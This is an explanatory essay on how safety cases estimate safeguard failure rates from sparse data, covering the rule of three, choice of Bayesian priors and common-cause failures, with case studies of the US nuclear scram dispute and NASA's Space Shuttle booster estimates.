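# Assumed failure rates for safeguards in safety cases when incident data are sparse

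## What a safety case claims about a safeguard, and what few failures can show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that builds or runs the system writes it, and a regulator or a customer decides whether to accept it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. After the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, British regulations began to require safety cases for offshore installations. Makers and operators of trains, cars, aircraft, medical devices, nuclear plants and weapons now write them too.

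Good design seldom removes a hazard completely. A refinery still holds fuel and a reactor still gives off heat, so much of a safety case's argument concerns safeguards, or protective barriers, which are the equipment, software, procedures and human responses that stop a hazard from causing harm. Examples include a relief valve and an operator who hears an alarm and stops a pump. A demand is an occasion on which a safeguard has to work, and the safeguard's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it does not. For equipment that runs continuously, such as a jet engine, engineers more often use a failure rate, which is the number of failures per unit of exposure, such as a flight hour or a reactor-year.

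In *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, Pasman and Rogers quote the British defence standard's purely verbal definition of a safety case, then point out that the target behind it is usually a number. Their example is a pacemaker whose maker claims a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 per year. When such a device goes on sale, nobody has observed it for nearly long enough to check this rate, so the maker has to support the figure in some other way. Nuclear engineers, space agencies, aircraft makers and, more recently, AI companies have faced the same difficulty.

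A bad safety case can be worse than none, because people rely on it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft was lost over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, judged its safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and believed that a competent one would have saved the aircraft. Hawkins connects this to a complaint by Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook the rest. That bias can easily affect an assumed failure probability when data are sparse, because almost any number is consistent with them.

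### From demands to accidents

One line of arithmetic connects a safeguard to an accident:

accident frequency = demand frequency × probability that every safeguard fails

A fuel tank's filling control might break down about once in ten years, causing the tank to start overfilling. The tank has two safeguards to prevent a spill: an alarm that prompts an operator to stop the pump, and a valve that shuts the inlet automatically. If the company will tolerate no more than one spill in 100,000 years, the alarm and the valve may fail together on no more than 1 demand in 10,000.

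Probabilistic risk assessment repeats this calculation for a whole plant. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside power. For each event they draw a tree that branches wherever a safeguard works or fails. They multiply the probabilities along every path and add up the paths that end in damage. Starting events are often common enough to count, but several good safeguards fail together too rarely for that, so the result depends heavily on the failure probabilities the analysts put in. If the combined failure probability for the alarm and the valve is ten times too low, the company's estimate of how many spills to expect will also be ten times too low.

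### Where the number comes from

Failure probabilities come from five sources, and most safety cases mix them. The most direct source is the safeguard's own operating record, which shows how many real demands were placed on it and how many times it failed. Using that ratio to predict future failures assumes that future demands will be like past ones and that the safeguard has not changed. The record usually contains too few demands. For example, the shut-off valve on the imaginary tank has about three real demands in thirty years.

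Tests create demands on purpose. Technicians can trip the valve every month, and a software team can run thousands of simulated emergencies overnight. Relying on the results assumes that the tests are as hard as real emergencies. A valve that closes when clean fuel is standing in the pipe may still stick at full flow with grit in its seat.

When nobody can test the whole safeguard often enough, analysts model it from its parts. Suppose the valve breaks silently about once in 50 years, and technicians test it once a year. A break then stays hidden for six months on average, so the valve is out of action about 1% of the time and its probability of failure on demand is about 1 in 100. The model combines this with similar figures for the sensor, the wiring and the power supply. Its accuracy depends on how completely the analyst has listed the ways the parts can fail, alone or together. Pasman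 and Rogers put hazard identification and the definition of accident scenarios among the most serious problems in risk assessment, partly because no method can confirm that the list is complete.

The figures for the parts usually come from surrogate data, the failure record of similar equipment elsewhere, and oil and chemical companies often take them from standard tables. Somebody then has to judge whether the other equipment is similar enough in design, upkeep and surroundings. Pasman and Rogers say that some databases exist, but applicable data are scarce, descriptions of how each failure happened are poor, and companies withhold records for fear of publicity and lawsuits. Precursors, events in which some safeguards failed but the accident did not happen, can add a little to the record. Pasman and Rogers describe a method that pools 20 or 30 years of alarms, emergency shutdowns and small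 leaks, if necessary from a whole industry, to estimate the frequency of a disaster that no single plant has had. The method works if the disaster would begin in the same way as the small events.

That leaves expert judgement, which is often needed when data are sparse or do not apply, or when an issue is too uncertain or complex to model (Xing and Morrow, 2024). The source is *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, a manual for US nuclear regulators. Anyone who relies on expert judgement assumes that the experts can roughly gauge their own uncertainty.

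Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, ran a small experiment on how experts form such judgements. Twelve specialists in safety systems heard a 20-minute presentation about a safety function, based on a case study from a European nuclear research project. They could ask for more information, then saw what the others had asked for, and could discuss their decisions at the end. Three doubted the system so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it met safety integrity level 2 or better, which means that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100. Yet their answers implied a failure probability of 0.01, the upper limit of the level 2 band.

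The two results are compatible because belief about a small probability is lopsided. A safeguard expected to fail 3 times in 1,000 can be only slightly better than expected, but it can be much worse, and those worse possibilities pull the average up. For a typical lopsided curve, Bloomfield and colleagues calculated that an expert whose most likely value is 0.003, but who is only about two-thirds sure that the true value is below 0.01, holds an average of about 0.01. The accident formula needs the average because the chance that the safeguard fails on the next demand depends on all the failure rates the expert thinks possible. Using the most likely value instead understates the risk, in this case by a factor of about three, and the understatement would be larger under a worst-case reading of the remaining doubt. Nobody knew the true failure probability of the system in the experiment, so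 we can't tell whether the three doubters or the other nine were closer to it.

Pasman and Rogers say that, with so many choices to make, independent analysts of the same plant can reach results that differ by orders of magnitude, especially when they leave out the uncertainties. It therefore helps to know how much of the result the data can determine.

### No failures in n demands

If a safeguard has met n demands without failing, its observed failure rate is zero, but that is not a credible estimate of its true failure probability. A more useful estimate is the highest failure probability reasonably consistent with that record. If the safeguard fails with probability p on each demand, the chance of n successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95% upper bound on p, meaning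 that a safeguard with a higher failure probability would have had less than a 5% chance of meeting n demands without a failure.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have operated on more than 30 patients. The approximation is less accurate with fewer patients. For ten patients it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

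Under the rule, supporting a claimed failure probability of 1 in 100 takes about 300 demands without a failure, 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000, and the fuel tank's target of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. At one test a month, 30,000 tests would take 2,500 years. A company with a hundred such tanks could finish in 25 years, but only by treating the hundred sets of safeguards as if they were one. If one failure occurs, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 47,000 demands in total, with no second failure, to meet the same target.

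The safeguard may still be reliable. One that has met 300 demands without failing may fail once in 100 demands or once in a million, and we cannot tell which from the record.

### How much the prior matters

The accident formula needs an average, but 3/*n* is a bound. Bayesian statistics can provide an average, but it also requires a prior, which is what one believes about the failure probability before counting the data. The beta distributions are a convenient family of priors. Each has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and works like an imaginary record of *a* failures in *a* + *b* demands. After *k* real failures in *n* real demands, the estimate is (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

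Someone who wants to add as little opinion as possible might choose the Jeffreys prior, in which a and b are both one half. The estimate is then (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). For 1,000 demands, this gives 0.0005 with no failures and 0.0015 with one, so a single failure triples the estimate. Another popular choice is the flat prior, with a and b both equal to 1, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand.

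| Failures in 1,000 demands | Observed fraction | Jeffreys estimate | Flat-prior estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0015 | 0.0020 | 0.0047 |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 | 0.0030 | 0.0063 |

When there are no failures, the flat prior gives an estimate twice as high as the other prior does, and a safety case could cite either, since both sound neutral. After 20 failures the two estimates differ by only about 2%, so the choice of prior no longer matters.

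Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object to both. A symmetrical prior puts half its weight on failure probabilities above 50%, which hardly anybody believes about a medical treatment or a safety valve. They prefer a prior based on what people already know. Their main example is a new contrast agent, a substance injected to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The new one has been given to 167 patients, and none had a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent.

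Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior with an average risk of 0.15%, equal to the old agent's risk, and a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their average falls to 0.022% and their upper bound is 0.11%, sixteen times lower than the previous bound from the same data.

The estimate fell to a seventh of its starting value after only 167 patients without a reaction. That record is weak evidence of any improvement, because if the new agent carried exactly the old risk, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reaction in a group that size. The estimate fell so far because the prior curve that fits those two reasonable-sounding judgements places about two-thirds of its weight on risks below one in a million. It therefore already contains a strong belief that the new agent is almost harmless, and a short record without reactions is enough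 to make that belief dominate the estimate. Winkler and colleagues are right that a prior should hold real knowledge, but two summary figures do not determine its shape, and in a safety case the person choosing it often wants a low answer. A reviewer can reasonably ask for the whole curve and for the result under a different one.

Using the upper bound is not always the cautious choice either. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 13,000 for the test's false-positive rate. With that figure, the chance that the baby was really ill is 1.8%. With an average based on what medical experts knew of the test, it is 5.3%, so the pessimistic assumption about the test made the illness look less likely. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been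 Observed* points out that multiplying several upper bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% implies, because several separate pieces of bad luck would be needed for every safeguard to be as poor as its record allows.

### Two safeguards and one cause

Multiplying failure rates can also err in the other direction, and by much more. Suppose the tank's alarm and its valve each fail on 1 demand in 100. If they fail independently, they fail together on 1 demand in 10,000, and the tank meets its target. But suppose both read from the same level gauge, or the same technician calibrates them on the same afternoon. One error can then disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

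The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which appears in the risk assessment handbook of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC. A fraction β of each component's failures strikes the whole group at once, and the remainder strikes components one at a time. If a tenth of the failures share a cause, then

probability that both fail = (0.9 × 0.01)² + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000081 + 0.001 = 0.001081

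or about 1 in 925. That is almost eleven times worse than the independent figure, and the tank now spills about once in 9,000 years. Shared causes account for more than 90% of the total. Adding a third safeguard of the same kind hardly helps. On paper, three independent barriers at 1 in 100 would fail together once in a million demands, but in this model they still fail about once in 1,000. The company would do better to buy a second gauge.

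The NRC handbook reserves this model for cases where information is limited or a simple approach is enough. The agency's own plant models use a more detailed version, the alpha-factor model, which also covers causes that disable two components out of three. Both models need a value for the shared fraction, and a tenth is only a round number. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives about 1% for motor-driven pumps that fail to start at US nuclear plants. At 1%, the tank's two safeguards would fail together about once in 5,000 demands, still twice as often as if they were independent. The fraction also depends on the cause, and is about 3.5% for pump failures caused by conditions around the pump, such as debris or heat.

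These fractions come from counting events, which have become rarer. US reactors recorded 164 common-cause events in the five years from 1997 to 2001, and 13 in the four years from 2017 to 2020. Events that disabled every component in a group fell from 25 to 2. Ma and colleagues expect this decline to make the fractions steadily harder to estimate, and they think a new method may be necessary.

The usual defence is diversity, which means using safeguards of different designs so that one flaw cannot affect them all. This is a good defence, but different designs can still share a vulnerable part. In 1998, at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee, the packing that seals a pump failed on two kinds of backup water pump, one driven by an electric motor and the other by a steam turbine. Their seals were vulnerable in the same way. The NRC handbook mentions the event but recommends that analysts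 leave such shared parts out of their models and treat the possible underestimate as an uncertainty. The reason given is that the data are too thin to produce a meaningful number. That is defensible, but it means a plant's headline risk figure can omit a kind of failure that has already happened.

### What the formulas take for granted

These calculations assume that all demands on the safeguard are alike, that their results are independent, that someone notices every failure, and that the safeguard doesn't change. Each assumption can be wrong without anyone noticing, and the resulting error is often easy to calculate.

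Suppose a valve has closed correctly 3,000 times, but only 30 of those closures were at full flow, when a spill would matter most. The upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000 across all closures, but about 1 in 10 at full flow.

Independence is a particular problem for software. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that a program that has failed in certain circumstances will always fail when exactly those circumstances recur. Likewise, a program that has passed a test will pass an exact repeat of it, so the repeat adds no evidence. If a program passes a thousand tests that consist of 20 different inputs, each run 50 times, the results provide only as much evidence as 20 passed tests. The upper bound on the failure probability is then about 14%, whereas applying the rule of three to all thousand tests would give 0.3%.

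If inspectors notice only half of the failures, a record of n demands with no observed failures supports an upper bound of 6/n on the failure rate, rather than the usual 3/n. No record, however long, can bound the rate of a kind of failure that leaves no trace.

Change is perhaps the hardest problem to deal with. A new sensor, a software update or a different maintenance crew makes a slightly different safeguard, and strictly the count should go back to zero. Nobody could run a plant that way, so engineers argue that the change does not matter and carry the old record over. The failure rate then rests partly on their judgement, even if it still looks like a statistic.

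The failure probability should also include doubt about the assumptions, which can outweigh everything else. Suppose a safeguard has passed 30,000 tests, but there is a 1% chance that the tests missed the conditions of a real emergency, in which case it would fail half the time. That possibility alone adds 0.005 to the failure probability, fifty times the 1 in 10,000 that the tests were meant to support. Researchers have proposed at least a dozen ways to turn such doubts into a numerical level of confidence. Pasman and Rogers report that Graydon and Holloway, in work published by NASA, tried twelve of them on awkward examples and found that each gave an implausible answer in at least one.

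## Reactor shutdown systems: one failure in 700 reactor-years

Operators or automatic controls stop a nuclear reactor quickly by inserting control rods into its core, which engineers call a scram. The rods absorb neutrons, and the chain reaction dies away within seconds. In a pressurized-water reactor, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, and the rods fall when circuit breakers cut the current. In a boiling-water reactor, high-pressure water pushes the rods up from below.

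Around 1980 the average American reactor had a disturbance that required a scram about ten times a year, often because its turbine had tripped. Engineers call these anticipated transients, since every plant will have many of them. The most dangerous ones cut the reactor off from its normal cooling, for example when valves close in the main steam line. Inserting the rods reduces the core's output to a level that the standby cooling can handle. If the rods stay out, the core produces more heat than the standby cooling can remove, and the pressure rises. This can burst pipes or deform the valves that the standby cooling depends on. Unless power and pressure come down within a few minutes, the water can fall below the top of the fuel, which may then melt.

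Other equipment can help, but it left little margin. *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram (ATWS)* (Minogue, 1983) gives figures for boiling-water reactors. Stopping the pumps that circulate water through the core cuts power to about 30% within a minute or so. If the main steam lines have closed, all the steam goes into a pool of water whose coolers can remove less than 5% of full power. Operators can also inject boron, which absorbs neutrons, but most plants' injection systems needed about half an hour to shut the reactor down.

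The American dispute over failed scrams began in 1969, when a consultant to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel that advises US nuclear regulators, pointed out that a common-cause failure could disable the scram system during a transient that required it. The regulators asked the reactor manufacturers to study the problem. The manufacturers found that the probability was negligible, but that such a failure could burst the reactor vessel or a pipe. In 1973 the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, concluded that the necessary reliability would be hard to verify. They wanted existing designs to be able to survive a failed scram, and later plants to have a second, separate shutdown system. The industry replied that scram systems were too reliable for the question to matter. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, the first comprehensive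 estimate of the risk from US reactors, seemed to support the industry's view.

The staff of the NRC, the commission's successor, responded in *Anticipated Transients Without Scram for Light Water Reactors* (1978). They pointed out that the two plants in the Reactor Safety Study were better equipped than many others to survive a failed scram. The study had also assumed that operators could inject boron in time, which later calculations contradicted. The staff then made their own estimate.

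### How the NRC reached 2 in 10,000

The staff started from the operating experience of commercial reactors in the United States and foreign reactors of similar design, which totaled nearly 700 reactor-years. They found one failure in that record that would have prevented a scram. It occurred in 1963 at Kahl, a small German boiling-water reactor whose scram system General Electric had designed and supplied.

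Technicians at Kahl replaced all the scram relays, tested the system and restarted the reactor. About two weeks later, a routine test showed that all or nearly all of the new relays had stuck. In normal running, an electric current held each relay's contacts closed, and a scram signal cut the current so that they would open. Engineers regard this arrangement as fail-safe because a power failure also causes a scram. But the manufacturer had not properly baked the relays' protective coating, and heat from the coils made the contacts stick together. This type of relay had a long and successful record, but production had moved to a new factory where the baking process was slightly different. Since every relay came from the same maker and worked in the same way, one flaw could disable them all. The test after installation missed the flaw because the relays had not yet been hot for long enough.

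To turn one failure in 700 reactor-years into a probability of failure on demand, the staff used the same method as for the fuel tank's silently broken valve, but with monthly tests, so that a fault stays hidden for half a month on average:

failure probability = failures per year × 1/24 of a year

Dividing 1 by 700 and then by 24 gives about 60 in a million. To allow for chance, the staff instead used statistical limits. Their 95% upper bound was 300 in a million. Their 50% value, the failure probability at which there would be an even chance of seeing at most one failure, was 110 in a million.

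For the rest of the calculation, however, the staff used 30 in a million, which included an allowance for better scram systems in future. They put the plausible range at 10 to 100 in a million. The industry later attacked the 30 in a million figure as far too high, although it was only about a quarter of the staff's own 50% value.

The staff also needed to know how often a reactor would depend on a scram. They took their data from a survey by the Electric Power Research Institute, or EPRI, the research organisation of the US electric utilities. In their first five years, plants had averaged about ten transients a year. Without a scram, about five of these would have had serious consequences at a pressurized-water reactor, and about eight at a boiling-water reactor. The staff settled on six for both:

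6 per year × 30 in a million = 180 in a million

or about 2 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Their objective was 1 in a million, 200 times lower. They also calculated that, even with some improvements already under way, there was about a 1% chance that a failed scram would melt a core somewhere in the country within three years. That was as large as the chance from all other causes together.

The staff argued that nobody could show scram systems to be reliable enough, not that the systems were unreliable. By the rule of three, supporting a failure probability of 1 in a million takes three million demands without a failure. At one test a month, that is 250,000 reactor-years, and the world then had about 150 nuclear power plants.

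### What the industry disputed

General Electric had made its own estimate by analyzing the system's components. Its analysts spent eight person-years on a 440-page study, which considered 659 ways components could fail and 72 common causes of failure. In slides for the NRC, General Electric (1978) put the result at 0.8 failures per million demands. With 3.5 significant transients a year, this meant about 3 failed scrams per million reactor-years, less than a sixtieth of the rate the NRC staff expected.

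Even that estimate missed the NRC's objective by a factor of three. General Electric called 1 in 100,000 a reasonable goal, which its estimate met, and concluded that no change was warranted. The NRC staff had valued the harm that a fix would directly prevent at $19 million to $47 million per boiling-water reactor. With General Electric's lower frequency, that value fell to between $0.3 million and $0.7 million.

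The NRC staff gave little weight to estimates of this type. Manufacturers' models either left out common-cause failures or used an arbitrary figure for them, and the staff thought these failures probably dominated the risk.

EPRI instead challenged how the staff had counted the operating record. Its analyst G. S. Lellouche made the argument to the commissioners in October 1980, at a meeting recorded in the NRC's *Presentation by GE, AIF, and G. Lellouche (EPRI) on Anticipated Transients Without Scram* (1980). Most of the estimates on both sides came from similar formulas, but they differed enormously because they used different inputs.

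| Estimate | Failures counted | Experience counted | 50% value, per million demands | 95% upper bound, per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1973 | 2 | 1,600 reactor-years, monthly tests | 69 | 160 |
| EPRI, first estimate | 0 | 110,000 demands | 3 | 13 |
| NRC staff, 1978 | 1 | nearly 700 reactor-years, monthly tests | 110 | 300 |
| EPRI, 1980, without Kahl | 0 | 900 reactor-years, 100 tests a year | 3.8 | 17 |
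| EPRI, 1980, with Kahl | 1 | 900 reactor-years, 100 tests a year | 9 | 24 |
| NRC staff, 1980 | 1 | 900 reactor-years, monthly tests | 80 | 220 |

The 1980 figures cover only the electrical part of the scram system. EPRI's first estimate is also too low by a factor of two because of a calculation error that the NRC staff found.

EPRI had left Kahl out because the manufacturer had since corrected the fault, an argument it called "rectifiability". The NRC staff answered with an example. Suppose a scram system has ten hidden flaws, each of which causes a failure once in 10,000 reactor-years. One of them will probably show up within the first 1,000 reactor-years, but correcting it removes only a tenth of the total failure rate. This is a strong argument for a system that rarely fails. The Kahl failure was useful evidence mainly because it suggested that there were other unknown flaws, which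 a better relay coating did not fix.

By 1980 Lellouche cared less about Kahl, since including it made his estimate only about two and a half times higher. He also accused the NRC staff, who had insisted on counting the single failure at Kahl, of dismissing other failures as irrelevant when it suited them. The staff wanted some pressurized-water reactors to have more relief valves, to limit the pressure after a failed scram. EPRI had found nine cases of a valve sticking open in about 300 reactor-years. A stuck-open valve drains water from the reactor, and EPRI argued that extra valves would add more risk than they removed. The staff replied that only one class of valve was relevant, which by Lellouche's account excluded all nine cases.

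The two sides also disagreed about which reactors to include. About 75,000 of the demands in EPRI's first estimate came from US Navy reactors, whose records are secret. EPRI had inferred the number from talking to people who knew the Navy's practice. The NRC staff had reviewed the Navy's systems and believed that EPRI had misread the experience, but they could not publish the evidence. They left out the Navy reactors because nobody could check the data openly. They also left out a real failure at the N-reactor in Hanford, Washington, which the Atomic Energy Commission had counted in 1973, because they now thought the reactor's scram system was too unlike those of commercial reactors.

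The number of tests mattered more than either of these, because testing twice as often halves the estimated failure probability. The NRC staff counted 12 full tests a year, and Lellouche counted about a hundred. He treated each test of a sensor channel as a test of the whole electrical system. A transient normally sets off at least two kinds of sensor, each with about four separate channels, and technicians test every channel roughly once a month, at different times. *NRC-EPRI ATWS Meeting Summary* (Thadani, 1980) records the staff's reply that testing one channel does not test the whole system, and that some common-cause failures might escape every test, however frequent. The staff added that extensive testing could cause new common-cause failures.

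Lellouche was partly right. If one cause has disabled every channel, testing any of them can reveal the fault, so staggered tests shorten the time it stays hidden. The staff had already made some allowance for this by using 15 in a million for the electrical part, somewhat below the 19 in a million that their formula gave for 50 tests a year. But staggering the tests helps only if they can detect the fault, and the first test at Kahl could not.

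EPRI and the staff also disagreed, though less, about how often transients occurred. EPRI counted an average of about 1.7 serious transients a year across both types of reactor, excluding those that began below a quarter of full power. It forecast that the rate would fall as plants matured. The staff preferred the average from the first five years, because few plants had run for much longer.

Neither side used a Bayesian prior, but both had to choose a confidence level, which took a similar amount of judgement. Lellouche chose the 50% value because it was equally likely to be too high or too low, and asked why anyone should prefer 95% to 99%. He acknowledged that the average would be about twice as high. The accident formula needs an average, so his figure was too low for it even if he had counted everything correctly.

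The last question was how likely a common-cause failure was. The staff cited an analysis of Fessenheim, a French plant, which assumed that a tenth of failures had a shared cause. Lellouche objected that, at this rate, the record should contain one or two cases in which every channel of two different kinds of sensor had failed together. It contained none, so he thought a hundredth was closer to the truth. This was a sensible use of the data for sensors, but it showed less about equipment that all the sensors feed into, such as relays and breakers.

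The record contained even less about the rods. Inserting about a fifth of them would probably keep the pressure within limits, so a dangerous failure required most of the rods to stick at once. Manufacturers argued that the drive mechanisms would wear out at different times and so would not jam simultaneously. The NRC staff agreed that nothing close to this had happened. But the record was consistent with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, and nobody could be sure that the manufacturers had thought of every cause. The staff therefore assumed that the rods and their drives were about as unreliable as the electrical part.

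### Browns Ferry 3 and Salem 1

On 28 June 1980, operators at the Browns Ferry 3 boiling-water reactor in Alabama began a scram as part of a planned shutdown, but 76 of the reactor's 185 control rods did not go in fully. The operators needed several more attempts over about a quarter of an hour to insert them all. In this design, the rods can rise only if the water above their pistons can drain into a set of pipes called the scram discharge volume, and part of that volume was already full of water.

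General Electric's study examined the scram discharge volume but concluded that sensors and electrical logic were the main source of unreliability. Less than two years after General Electric presented that result, a single cause acting through that volume blocked about 40% of a reactor's rods.

The commissioners raised Browns Ferry at the October 1980 meeting. Lellouche called it "not even an approximate ATWS" (anticipated transient without scram). He said that only a few percent of full power had remained, and that if the reactor had started at full power, about 10% would have remained, which the condenser could have handled. Commissioner Peter Bradford asked whether more water might have collected in the pipes and blocked more rods. Lellouche replied that this would have been a different event. Commissioner Joseph Hendrie agreed that Browns Ferry was weak evidence of the frequency of dangerous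 failures, but he thought it relevant to the reliability of scram systems. He also pointed out that Lellouche's hundred tests a year were of the electrical part, which had not caused the problem.

Lellouche was right about the consequences, but the dispute was about probability. Browns Ferry was a precursor that showed one cause could stop many control rods at once, which manufacturers had considered extremely unlikely. His reply did not rule out a worse case with more water in the pipes.

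The electrical part failed in February 1983, at the Salem 1 pressurized-water reactor in New Jersey. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, the reactor failed to scram automatically on 22 February and again on 25 February because neither of its two trip breakers opened, though either would have been enough. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times, the second time after about 30 seconds. Staff did not realise that the automatic system had failed on 22 February until they investigated the second failure. Poor maintenance had allowed excessive wear in the relays that were supposed to open the breakers.

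Salem also weakened the case for rectifiability. The NRC had warned plants about closely related breaker problems in bulletins in 1977 and 1979 and in a circular in 1981. Engineers knew about the fault and how to prevent it, but it still disabled both breakers.

The Salem failure was very unlikely under EPRI's estimate and unlikely under the NRC staff's. Roughly 70 US reactors, each with about ten transients a year, would have had about 1,600 transients between the October 1980 meeting and Salem. At EPRI's estimate of 3.8 failures per million demands, the chance of at least one failure of the electrical part in that time was about 0.6%. At the NRC staff's estimate of 30 per million, it was about 5%.

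### A rule without an agreed number

By then the NRC had three competing proposals for a rule. Its staff's proposal required a detailed analysis of each plant. Hendrie's relied mainly on a programme to maintain the reliability of scram systems. A group of 22 utilities proposed a fixed list of extra equipment for each manufacturer's reactors. Most companies that commented wanted no rule, but if there had to be one, the utilities' list was the most popular choice. Its cost was predictable, whereas the staff's proposal could have led to years of analysis.

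In July 1983 the staff recommended a rule based largely on the utilities' list, with a few additions. The draft rule noted the long disagreement about the correct value for reliability and said it would be more useful for each plant to set its own benchmark and compare its performance with that.

The staff still needed a number to justify the cost, and a task force kept the old 30 in a million. The utilities said the true value could be five to ten times lower. But the failure at Salem suggested a higher value, because one failure in about 250 reactor-years at plants built by Westinghouse, Salem's manufacturer, implied about 200 in a million. The task force expected this to fall to about 60 in a million once those plants had a second automatic way to open the breakers, which the NRC was about to require. The NRC was now discounting a failure because of a repair, much as EPRI had done with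 Kahl, but it had a better case because the repair added a different mechanism as well as correcting the original fault.

The task force estimated the cost of a failed scram with unacceptable consequences at $10 billion and assumed 30 more years of operation. At a Westinghouse plant, a separate circuit to start the backup water supply and stop the turbine would cost $2.8 million and prevent $9.4 million of expected damage. For the other manufacturers' plants, the main equipment packages also had benefits a little over three times their cost. These benefits are proportional to the assumed failure probability. If the utilities' lowest figures were right, every package would have cost more than it saved. The economic case for the rule therefore depended on the failure probability, although the rule itself avoided a decision about it. The staff also had a reason for the extra scram systems that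 depended less on this probability. They wanted to prevent accidents and reduce the ways one cause could defeat a scram.

The commission issued the rule in 1984. The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003) reports that all pressurized-water reactors installed a separate way to stop the turbine and start the backup water supply. Those built by Combustion Engineering and by Babcock & Wilcox also installed a second scram system of a different design. Boiling-water reactors added another way to trigger control rod insertion and an automatic trip for their circulation pumps, along with better emergency procedures or more powerful boron injection.

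The target had also changed. In 1973 the regulators wanted no more than one unacceptable event of this kind in 10 million reactor-years. The target was one in a million in 1978, and one in 100,000 by the time of the rule. The definitions changed too, so the three targets are not fully comparable, but the last is the figure General Electric had called reasonable in 1978.

The 2003 review found that no scram system had failed completely since 1984. As EPRI had expected, disturbances had become less frequent. Automatic scrams had fallen from about 4 per reactor-year in 1983 to about 0.5 since 1997, which alone cut the expected number of failed scrams by a factor of eight. The review also found that the typical plant from each of the four manufacturers now met the target of 1 in 100,000, and that the rule had cost less than expected.

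The review could not settle the original argument about reliability. Its estimates of the failure probability were about ten times lower than those made before the rule, but their uncertainty bounds ran from 1.8 to 57 in a million. They came from a model of the system combined with failure rates for its components, the same general approach that the NRC staff had distrusted in 1978. The direct record is weaker evidence. About 100 US reactors ran from 1984 to 2001, when the review was completed, which gives some 1,700 reactor-years. With no failures and monthly tests, the staff's old formula gives a 95% upper bound of about 70 in a million, so any claim of much greater reliability depends on the model.

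New problems had also appeared. Plants were leaving fuel in the reactor for longer, and in some cases the fuel assemblies had bent, so control rods went in slowly or not all the way. Nobody had considered this when the NRC wrote the rule. Circuit breakers also continued to cause trouble.

In 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, complained more broadly in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Failing the Grade* that plants' risk studies used failure rates that did not match the plants' experience. For scram systems, this is hard to test at any one plant, because its record is far too short to confirm or refute a failure probability of a few in a million. But some inputs did look doubtful. The NRC review found that risk studies of boiling-water reactors used very different assumptions about how reliably operators would respond to a failed scram, although the plants had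 similar designs, procedures and training.

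## Space Shuttle boosters: 1 in 100,000 against the launch record

The regulators in the scram dispute had one relevant failure to count. NASA, the US space agency, had more than a hundred rocket failures it could use to estimate a failure rate for the Space Shuttle's boosters, but its managers disregarded them.

The Shuttle flew from 1981 to 2011. A winged orbiter carried the crew, an external tank held liquid fuel for the orbiter's main engines, and two solid-fuel boosters supplied most of the thrust at lift-off. The boosters could not be shut down once they were burning, and after the first four flights the crew had no ejection seats. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments and were the barrier that kept hot gas away from the fuel tank.

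NASA's managers distrusted failure probabilities. According to Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, analysts had calculated during the Apollo Moon programme that the chance of success was below 5%, and the agency's administrator ended the work for fear that the numbers would do lasting harm. Apollo then succeeded. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that the estimate was far too low because the analysts had combined deliberately pessimistic values for all the subsystems. NASA blamed the method, and for the Shuttle it relied mainly on lists of critical parts and on qualitative reviews.

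The Shuttle was to launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered probe bound for Jupiter, and a launch accident could have scattered the plutonium. NASA therefore had to supply a launch safety analysis, which required a probability of booster failure.

### Estimates from 1 in 12 to 1 in 100,000

The first study identified the boosters as the greatest risk and found that comparable rockets had failed in about 1 launch in 40. According to Jones, NASA replaced this with an "engineering judgment" of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained of an "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction", and thought the record suggested about 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis and put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000. Paté-Cornell and Dillon say this figure was the opinion of NASA's experts, who did not have to support it with any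 formal analysis.

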